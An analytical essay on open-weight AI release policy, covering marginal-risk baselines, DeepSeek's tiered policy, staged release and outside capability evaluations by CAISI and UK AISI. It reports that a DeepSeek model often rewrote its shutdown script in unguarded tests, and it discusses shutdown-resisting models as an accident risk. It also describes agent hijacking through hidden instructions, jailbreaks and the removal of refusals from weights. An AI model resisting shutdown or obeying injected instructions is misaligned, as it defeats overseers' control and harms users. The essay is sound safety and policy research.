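Two models with the same score on a hacking test can need very different hardware to run. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Meta's Code World Model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder did about equally well on Meta's hacking puzzles, but Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. At four bits per weight, the smaller model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card, while the larger takes up 240 gigabytes and needs a server.

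When it assessed Inkling, Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Developers could do this more systematically by comparing models at several budgets. Suppose the best existing model scores 60 but needs a $200,000 server, and the best model that runs on a $2,000 computer scores 35. A candidate that scores 55 on the cheaper computer is weaker than the best existing model, so it would pass an ordinary comparison. But for anyone limited to the cheaper computer, it is an improvement of 20 points. Renting a server narrows this difference, but the rental company may notice what its customers are doing.

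An attacker can remove the refusals from either the new model or the one it is compared with. For misuse, the relevant comparison is therefore between copies without refusals, after equal effort to train their abilities further. OpenAI's comparison did not meet this standard because only gpt-oss received the further training.

The argument from substitution is weaker for accidents. It assumes a malicious person who picks the best available tool, but a model that resists shutdown can cause harm without any such person. Suppose 10,000 companies run one such model, and then 10,000 companies start running a second, equally unreliable one. If the second model's users had no AI agent before, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles. If they all switched from the first model, it stays about the same. The marginal risk of the second model therefore depends on who adopts it and what they used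 before, which capability tests don't measure.

### Who sets the baseline

Comparing a release with existing models uses their risk as the baseline, whether or not anyone judged that risk acceptable. People outside the company that released them often can't tell whether anyone did. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. RAND's later review suggests that thorough evaluation is rare.

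Özcan and colleagues also warn that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Every other developer can then point to that model as the baseline, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reply that a baseline describes what is already available, and that using it does not endorse the earlier release. They are right about any single decision, since a second company cannot undo a mistaken release by withholding its own model. The approach is less convincing as a rule for the whole industry, because only the first company to reach a new level of risk would have to justify it, and that company may not follow the rule at all.

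### How small additions add up

Small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Let R₀ be the expected harm before a series of releases and Rₙ the expected harm after n of them. The marginal risks, R₁ − R₀, R₂ − R₁ and so on, sum to Rₙ − R₀. If a rule lets each release increase expected harm by at most m, then n releases can increase it by as much as n × m without any developer breaking the rule.

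Suppose developers treat a 2% rise in expected harm as immaterial. After 35 such rises, expected harm would have doubled, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2. The log of open-weight releases from the summer of 2026 lists fifteen notable releases in 29 days. If one in five releases at that rate raised expected harm by 2%, expected harm would double in about eleven months.

If each new model only equals the best existing one, the marginal risk from misuse stays close to zero. But GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each became the most cyber-capable open-weight model within a few months of one another. Harm need not rise as fast as capability, because defences may also improve, partly through defenders using the same models. To find out whether it does, someone has to track the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

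### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy uses comparison with existing models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. The company published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* about a week after Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813. The policy covers four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This domain includes self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

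In each domain, DeepSeek runs capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations, which test what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish as open weights must also undergo the tests without the filters that protect the hosted service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This comes closer to testing what people will download, but the refusals trained into the weights remain. A worst-case test would remove both the filters and the refusals.

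DeepSeek then compares the candidate with two sets of reference models. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other contains the world's leading models available only through controlled services. The result puts the candidate in one of three tiers in each domain:

| Tier | Level in the domain | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
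| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the committee must also approve |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek does not use overall rankings because a model that is behind on average could still lead in one dangerous area. An L3 result in a single domain triggers the strictest conditions.

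A *red-line analysis* assesses how close the model's remaining risk is to a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The policy refers to categories of red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI has also assessed a DeepSeek model for a fee. The analysis measures a model against a limit, and comparison with the reference models determines only whether DeepSeek has to do the analysis.

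For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that still work after release. That should favour measures such as filtering the training data over filters on a website. DeepSeek also has to consider releasing the model in phases.

The policy addresses the problem of small additions, at least on paper. According to 程, each risk estimate records five things: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, the model's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution makes it harder to overlook, but only a limit on the total would stop it from growing.

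If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It may pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Hosting a model and releasing its weights require separate approvals, so DeepSeek can offer a model through its own service while it keeps testing the weights, or without ever releasing them.

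The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee's permanent members all work for the company that wants to release the model.

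DeepSeek also promises a model card with each release of a general-purpose model. The card must give the version and release date, confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, and summarise the results and the reasons for releasing it. DeepSeek scored zero on Abraham and Bucknall's questions about linking safety evaluations to versions, so this would be a clear improvement. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders may not learn how wide the margin is. 程 sees quantifying the margin as one of the policy's real tests. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

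Concordia AI's capability results suggest that V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every domain, yet the model often rewrote its shutdown script when it ran without guardrails. Under DeepSeek's policy, risk depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but 刘 describes the tiers as a comparison of capability, while 程 describes them as a comparison of risk. If capability alone decides the tier, a weak model with bad tendencies would not undergo the red-line analysis.

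### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented and represent dangerous capability in one domain, such as cyberattacks. Every company except Company C follows DeepSeek's rules. At the start, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80.

Company A's candidate scores 65. This is above 60 but below 80, so the candidate is L2. Company A carries out a red-line analysis, gets its committee's approval and publishes the weights. The best open-weight model now scores 65.

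A week later, Company B has a candidate model that scores 64. It is now rated L1 and needs no red-line analysis. If Company B had finished two weeks earlier, the same model would have been rated L2, though it would have been no more dangerous.

Company C, which has no such policy, then publishes a model that scores 78. Company D's candidate scores 76. Suppose a careful red-line analysis would put the unacceptable level at 75. Company D's model exceeds that level, but it is L1 because Company C's model scores higher, so nobody has to do the analysis.

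A fixed rule would treat these models differently. Suppose that every model scoring 60 or more needs a red-line analysis and that nobody may release weights at 75 or above:

| Candidate | Score | Best open model at the time | Tier by comparison | Under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 65 | 60 | L2 | Analysis required |
| Company B's | 64 | 65 | L1 | Analysis required |
| Company D's | 76 | 78 | L1 | No release |

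With fixed limits, the order of the releases doesn't matter. Defenders of comparison may well be right that Company D's model adds little to the harm that Company C's has already made possible. But fixed limits at least require Company D to find out how dangerous its model is, a step it can skip under comparison.

DeepSeek's policy is probably less mechanical than the example makes it look. L1 models still go through the tests in all four domains, and DeepSeek says it will not proceed if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. Because the policy relies on expert judgement, staff could treat a score of 64 as matching 65 and do the extra analysis. They should, since few safety tests can reliably detect a one-point difference.

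A model's tier can also change between testing and release. Suppose Company A tests its model in March and finds it to be L2, but a rival publishes a model that scores 70 before Company A finishes its red-line analysis. Company A's model is then L1 on the day of release. A new closed model can also lower a candidate's tier. A candidate that scores 82 is L3 while the best closed model scores 80, but becomes L2 once a closed model reaches 90.

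These changes nearly always make the rules looser. The strongest open-weight model is unlikely to get weaker, because its weights stay in circulation, and the best closed models usually improve too. The exceptions are corrections, such as finding that a reference model's score came from leaked test questions or that better tools raise the candidate's own score. A cautious developer would therefore repeat the comparison just before release but keep the stricter of the two tiers.

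### Withholding weights above a fixed threshold

An absolute threshold is a level of dangerous capability above which a developer does not release weights, whatever other models exist. Its supporters reason that because a release is permanent and users can remove the safeguards, the model's capabilities are the main thing a developer still controls. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks effectively, and should withhold or restrict access where there are credible threats of misuse. They also consider it a serious mistake to wait for clear evidence of harm, which could arrive only after a dangerous model was in circulation.

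A threshold also lets a developer commit in advance. A developer that decides only after training an expensive model and watching a rival release something similar has a strong incentive to conclude that the extra risk is small. Having published a limit a year earlier makes that conclusion harder to justify.

A single company's limit may delay harm even if other companies ignore it. If open-weight rivals would take another six months to match a model, withholding it gives defenders about six months to prepare. Once a comparable model is available, most of that benefit is gone, because attackers can use the rival's model while honest users lose a potentially safer one. The remaining reason to withhold is to support a limit that others might adopt. The case for thresholds is therefore much stronger for a shared standard than for one company's policy. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted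 standard in 2025.

Choosing the right threshold is also difficult. A test score means little until someone connects it to harm in the world, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices. OpenAI defines its "High" level by that kind of help, but still described its decision about gpt-oss as a holistic judgement. The appropriate level can also change. If software makers learn to fix flaws much faster, a hacking ability that was too dangerous to release one year might be tolerable the next. A fixed threshold therefore needs occasional revision too, but it should be revised because the likely harm has changed. A rival's release justifies a revision only to the extent that it changes how much harm a developer can prevent by withholding its own model.

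A developer could combine the two approaches by using comparison to save effort on models that are clearly behind and well below any red line, and requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed score. This would be a small change to DeepSeek's policy, which already has both elements but exempts a candidate from the analysis whenever a stronger open-weight model exists.

### Releasing a model in stages

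In a *staged release*, a developer widens access to a model step by step instead of choosing at once between keeping it closed and publishing its weights. Thinking Machines proposes to decide each step by assessing both the model and the defences outside it. The assessment of the model covers what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The assessment of defences covers whether organisations can fix their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have AI tools that strengthen defences on a large scale.

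Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that each increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The intermediate stages are meant to give defenders a head start. A developer can first give access to vetted defenders, or offer the model through a service it monitors. It can also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. At each step, Thinking Machines wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

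The advantage of giving defenders a model first is easiest to see in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks. Defenders who get such a model first can fix many of the flaws before attackers can use it to find them. If everyone gets it on the same day, the result depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. A head start probably helps less against biological threats, because new vaccines take much longer to develop than software updates.

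Staged release works better than a single decision when the models available for comparison keep changing. A developer can hold back a model that would be the first of its kind and publish it later, when defences have improved. Thinking Machines expects some models to become less risky in this way. The marginal risk also falls if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, but that is a weaker reason to publish, because the total risk has risen. A developer that records why it moved to the next stage can distinguish between these two reasons.

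In the stages before a developer releases the weights, it can still close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. These stages also provide evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot fully replace. But this evidence comes from people who accept monitoring and use the model behind filters, and the people most likely to misuse the weights may wait for the download. A year of hosted use with little misuse is therefore weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe.

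Thinking Machines warns that AI capabilities advance so fast that the stages of a release have to move quickly for what defenders learn to remain relevant. A developer that spends a year on them may publish a model that few people want, with test results that are a year old. Before the final stage, it needs to test the exact weights it is about to publish, without the guardrails, against the attacks and reference models available at that time.

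## How outside evaluators keep up with releases

A developer decides what to test before a release and how much to publish, so users depend on outside evaluators for an independent check. These evaluators include government institutes, non-profits, security companies and rival developers. All of them risk finishing an evaluation just as the next version arrives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out four weeks before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

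### Release and assessment dates

The table gives 2026 dates for five sets of weights, with days since launch in brackets. For GLM-5.2, the count starts on 16 June, when Z.ai published the weights.

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights | Outside assessment | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 | 24 April | 24 April | CAISI, 1 May (7) | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August (111) |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June, for subscribers | 16 June | CAISI, dated 8 July (22), published 17 July (31) | GLM-5.3, 14 August (59) |
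| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Promised by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July (7) | Kimi K3.1, later in 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | Later in August | Concordia AI, 25 November (104) | — |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Promised for about 28 August | CAISI, 17 September (34) | — |

Lambert (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that GLM-5.2 reached Z.ai's paying subscribers on a Saturday, three days before the weights came out. CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July, but the summary's publication date is 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it on the day it came out. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published K3's weights. Interconnects' index gives 4 September as the date for GLM-5.3, a week later than Z.ai had planned.

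CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were public for only 28 of the 59 days between the model's release and GLM-5.3's launch. CAISI published the report nine days after the date printed on it, so the wait was longer than that date suggests. The main finding, that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, soon lost its practical value. Moonshot had launched K3 the day before CAISI published, and within a week UK AISI and CAISI had placed K3 above GLM-5.2 in cyber capability. The findings about GLM-5.2's safeguards were still useful to anyone who kept running it.

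Outside test results came sooner for the first version of V4 Pro, 0424, than for its revision, 0813. CAISI published capability results for 0424 a week after its release, so users had them for most of the 111 days before the revision. Users of 0813 waited 104 days for Concordia AI's report. If DeepSeek had also replaced 0813 after 111 days, the report would have been current for one week. DeepSeek may have commissioned the tests well after the release, so the delay doesn't show that Concordia AI worked slowly. Concordia AI also tested for manipulation and loss of control, which CAISI's evaluation of 0424 did not cover.

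Narrower evaluations usually come out sooner. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, published a general capability score for GLM-5.2 one day after the weights appeared, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated the model within nine days, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's broader reports took 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated in late 2025.

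CAISI's cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 came 34 days after the model's release. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), came after 46 days, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own after 77. The institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

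### How evaluators save time

Computation is a small part of the cost of testing most models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Building the tests, getting a new model to run properly and reading the results probably cost an institute far more, so most shortcuts reduce that work.

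One shortcut is to test only the likely leaders. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each might have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. This works if the aim is to find the most an attacker could do with any open model. It gives no information about derivatives, or about the safeguards of widely used models that don't lead in anything. Kimi K2 Thinking was the leading Chinese model of its time, but a month after its release it had only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

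An evaluator can also publish preliminary results. UK AISI and CAISI released theirs on K3 after seven days and updated the page on 12 August. They estimated K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. ExploitBench covers only browser attacks, and other kinds of hacking may need different skills. Still, the benchmark showed that K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

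Scores from quick reports can also be hard to compare with scores from other reports. The K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither report explains the difference, which may come from changes to the software around the model. Comparing K3's 32% with the older figure would put K3's lead at 10.6 points instead of 8.

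*Private benchmarks* save time because an evaluator can reuse them for longer before they leak into training data. In CAISI's PortBench, a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new versions work. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, the two were much closer, at 75% and 79%. Familiarity with the public tasks may have helped GLM-5.2, though the tests also measure different skills. However, outsiders can't check a private test's questions or scoring. The test also stays private only if the evaluator runs the model itself, since a hosted service receives every question.

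Automated red-teaming does some of the searching for attacks that experts would otherwise do by hand. CAISI used it to study *agent hijacking*, in which someone hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document so that an AI agent reading it carries out a malicious task. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the best one for each model and situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI's software then searched for new attacks suited to each model, in five independent runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. To keep the search manageable, CAISI limited it to one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions. The ranking might differ with other tasks or delivery methods, or with a better search program.

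### Testing before the weights appear

Of these shortcuts, only testing a hosted model before its weights come out can influence the release. The time available for this was three days for GLM-5.2, a planned eleven days for K3, and two weeks for GLM-5.3.

Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that a few launch partners got access first and that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. An analyst told them that, to the analyst's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic,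 which permanently require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software.

Two weeks is enough for a quick test but not for the kind of report that takes CAISI a month. Artificial Analysis scored the hosted GLM-5.3 four days after launch (SemiAnalysis, 2026), but CAISI published only after the weights were out. A developer could still learn of an evaluator's findings privately before then.

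Results from this period may not apply to the weights that people later download, because of the host's filters and because the developer may still be changing the model. Z.ai had promised to strengthen its safeguards during the two weeks, so a safeguard test from the first days might not reflect the released weights. Capability results are more likely to carry over, because two weeks leaves little time for major new training. The hosting arrangement can also restrict the tests, as it did for K3. Once the weights are available, an evaluator can repeat a few tests on them and check whether the scores match. UK AISI planned to test K3 again at that point, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

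GLM-5.3 still lacked strong safeguards after the delay. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in this result. The study also compared downloaded weights with models that probably had filters as well as safety training. The comparison fairly shows what an attacker faces in each case, but not which developer's safety training is better.

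Security company Irregular tested the released checkpoint of GLM-5.3 rather than the hosted service. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of 13 multistage attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In separate tests, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Running a model offline doesn't solve this problem, because the code is already in the weights. A test of the hosted version before release would have had the same problem.

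### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the tests. CAISI cautions that testing a version hosted by Z.ai or another provider might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

CAISI used the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. To check for errors in its setup and damage from the compression, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. This is good evidence that the model was working properly, but it does not establish that the FP8 copy refuses harmful requests as often as the 16-bit one. Kadadekar found that compressed models can keep their quality while losing refusals,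 so the safeguard results strictly apply only to the FP8 copy.

The choice of prompt also affected scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. An evaluator in a hurry could easily have missed the recommendation and underestimated the model.

The table gives some of the capability results, in per cent.

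| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | — | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting tools) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
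| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models in hacking and in the private programming test, but close to them in science and mathematics. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but put it well below even Opus 4.6 in software engineering because of the PortBench result.

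Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how CAISI phrased it. The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving the purpose out. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

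Thirty requests can reveal only large differences. If a model complied with 3 of them, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 2% to 27%. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show how useful they would be to an attacker.

CAISI says it did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the model-level safeguards removed. It describes its results as a lower bound because they measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone. This matters little for exploit development, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse those requests. It matters more in biology, where a modified copy would presumably answer more questions, and the report doesn't show how good those answers would be. An outside assessment like this one therefore cannot replace a worst-case test, although CAISI had the weights and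 could have run one.

CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without system-level filters, but their model-level safeguards were still in place. Any refusals learned in safety training could have lowered these models' scores. If so, the true gap in cyber capability is larger than the measured one.

### One scale for different tests

Evaluators replace their tests as models improve, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. CAISI compares them with *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale.

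If a is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((b - a)/400)).

When a and b are equal, the exponent is 0 and p is 1/2, a 50% chance. If the model is 200 points above the task, the exponent is -200/400 = -0.5. Since 10^-0.5 is about 0.316, p is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. CAISI writes the formula in different units, but its charts use this scale.

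In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999, and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

An invented example, in which all tasks within a test are equally hard, shows how the method compares models that took different tests. Model A solves 50% of test X and 24% of test Y. If A's ability is 1,000, then X has a difficulty of 1,000 and Y a difficulty of 1,200, because a model 200 points below a task succeeds 24% of the time. Model B takes only Y and solves half of it, so its ability is 1,200. The formula predicts that B would solve 76% of X.

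The comparison works only because model A took both tests. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether B did better than A or had easier questions. The starting value of 1,000 is arbitrary, and only the differences matter. In practice, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI's overall scale for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and estimated from these that it would have solved 32% of the full set.

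The formula's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability. A model with extra training in hacking will do better on hacking tasks than its overall score predicts, and worse on others. CAISI (called CAISSI in NIST's latest notices) reduces the problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. According to NIST, the guidance document NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. That at least lets readers see which assumptions the analysis makes.

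### What breaks when tests saturate

The formula also explains why evaluators learn so little from a test once it is *saturated*, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. If a model with a 50% success rate gains 100 points of ability, its rate rises to 64%, which is easy to detect. If it starts at 98%, the same gain raises the rate to only 98.9%. On OTIS-AIME 2025, GLM-5.2's score of 98.6% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so an improvement of that size would be indistinguishable from noise. Measuring ability with the same precision would take roughly 13 times as many questions at a 98% success rate as at 50%.

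A perfect score is even worse, because the ability that best fits it is infinite. GPT-5.5 got 100% on that test, so only harder tests can give it a sensible score. Mistakes in the answer key cause the opposite problem. If one of 30 questions has a wrong official answer, a model that is always right scores 96.7%, and that test alone can't place it more than about 585 points above the difficulty of the questions.

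Saturation also makes comparisons between model generations less reliable. New models solve nearly all the old tasks and old models fail nearly all the new ones, so neither set measures the gap between the models well. The estimate then depends on intermediate models that had moderate scores on both sets. Leaked questions distort the comparison further by making some old tests look easier for new models than they are.

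CAISI keeps older results from tests such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro in its calculations, which helps it compare older and newer models. It still has to add harder tests before the existing ones become too easy, and run some older models on the new tests. It can run older closed models only while their developers still offer them.

### How far open models trail

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. It calculated the gap by matching an open model to a closed one with similar results and counting the months between their releases. The comparison used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack. CAISI bases its estimates on its common scale.

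| Evaluator | Open model | Area | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
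| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's cyber capability, at least for short tasks. The larger figures mostly concern different abilities or a different model. CAISI's two overall figures are also not directly comparable, because it tested V4 Pro on abstract reasoning but lists no such benchmark for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro scored 46% on abstract reasoning and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so part of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six could come from the change of tests.

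The choice of tests has a much larger effect than random error. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results would put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of only about two months. CAISI says that it committed to its tests before seeing the results and that some of them are not public. These are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure more, but another evaluator could reasonably have picked or weighted the tests differently. CAISI weighted five domains equally but ran only one cyber benchmark on V4 Pro, so that benchmark counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined. If closed models gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about half a month.

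UK AISI's summary leaves out its least favourable result for open models. On the simulated corporate network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in cyber capability when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 of 32 has done much less than half the work.

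Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so it probably overestimates the gap slightly. Only eight of the short tasks are at expert level, so the comparison is least precise for the most dangerous skills. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests of models that UK AISI does not name, so outsiders can't check whether it compared like with like. A drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, with two models in the newer group, suggests a trend but isn't firm evidence of one.

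The length of the gap also depends on which release date an evaluator uses. K3 was available as a hosted service about eleven days before the date promised for its weights, and GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before its weights. Counting to the hosted launch instead of the weights release makes a four-month gap about a tenth shorter. For defenders worried about copies without safeguards, the relevant date is the weights release.

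A more serious limitation is that the method shows how long open models took to reach the level of Opus 4.6, but not how long they will take to match today's best closed model. UK AISI gives this caveat for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 were among the largest it had measured. Four months later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as having strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. That doesn't mean the two are equal. Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, and Irregular had first seen a similar progression through its attack scenarios in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

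### SaferAI and the models that refuse

SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2's abilities and safeguards with those of closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

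This leaves the comparison of cyber ability with Opus 4.7 incomplete, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. CAISI largely avoided the problem by testing closed models without their system-level filters, which requires the developer's cooperation. Evaluators without that access can run every test on an open-weight model but only some on a closed one. They may conclude that the two models are closer in ability than they are, or give up on the comparison.

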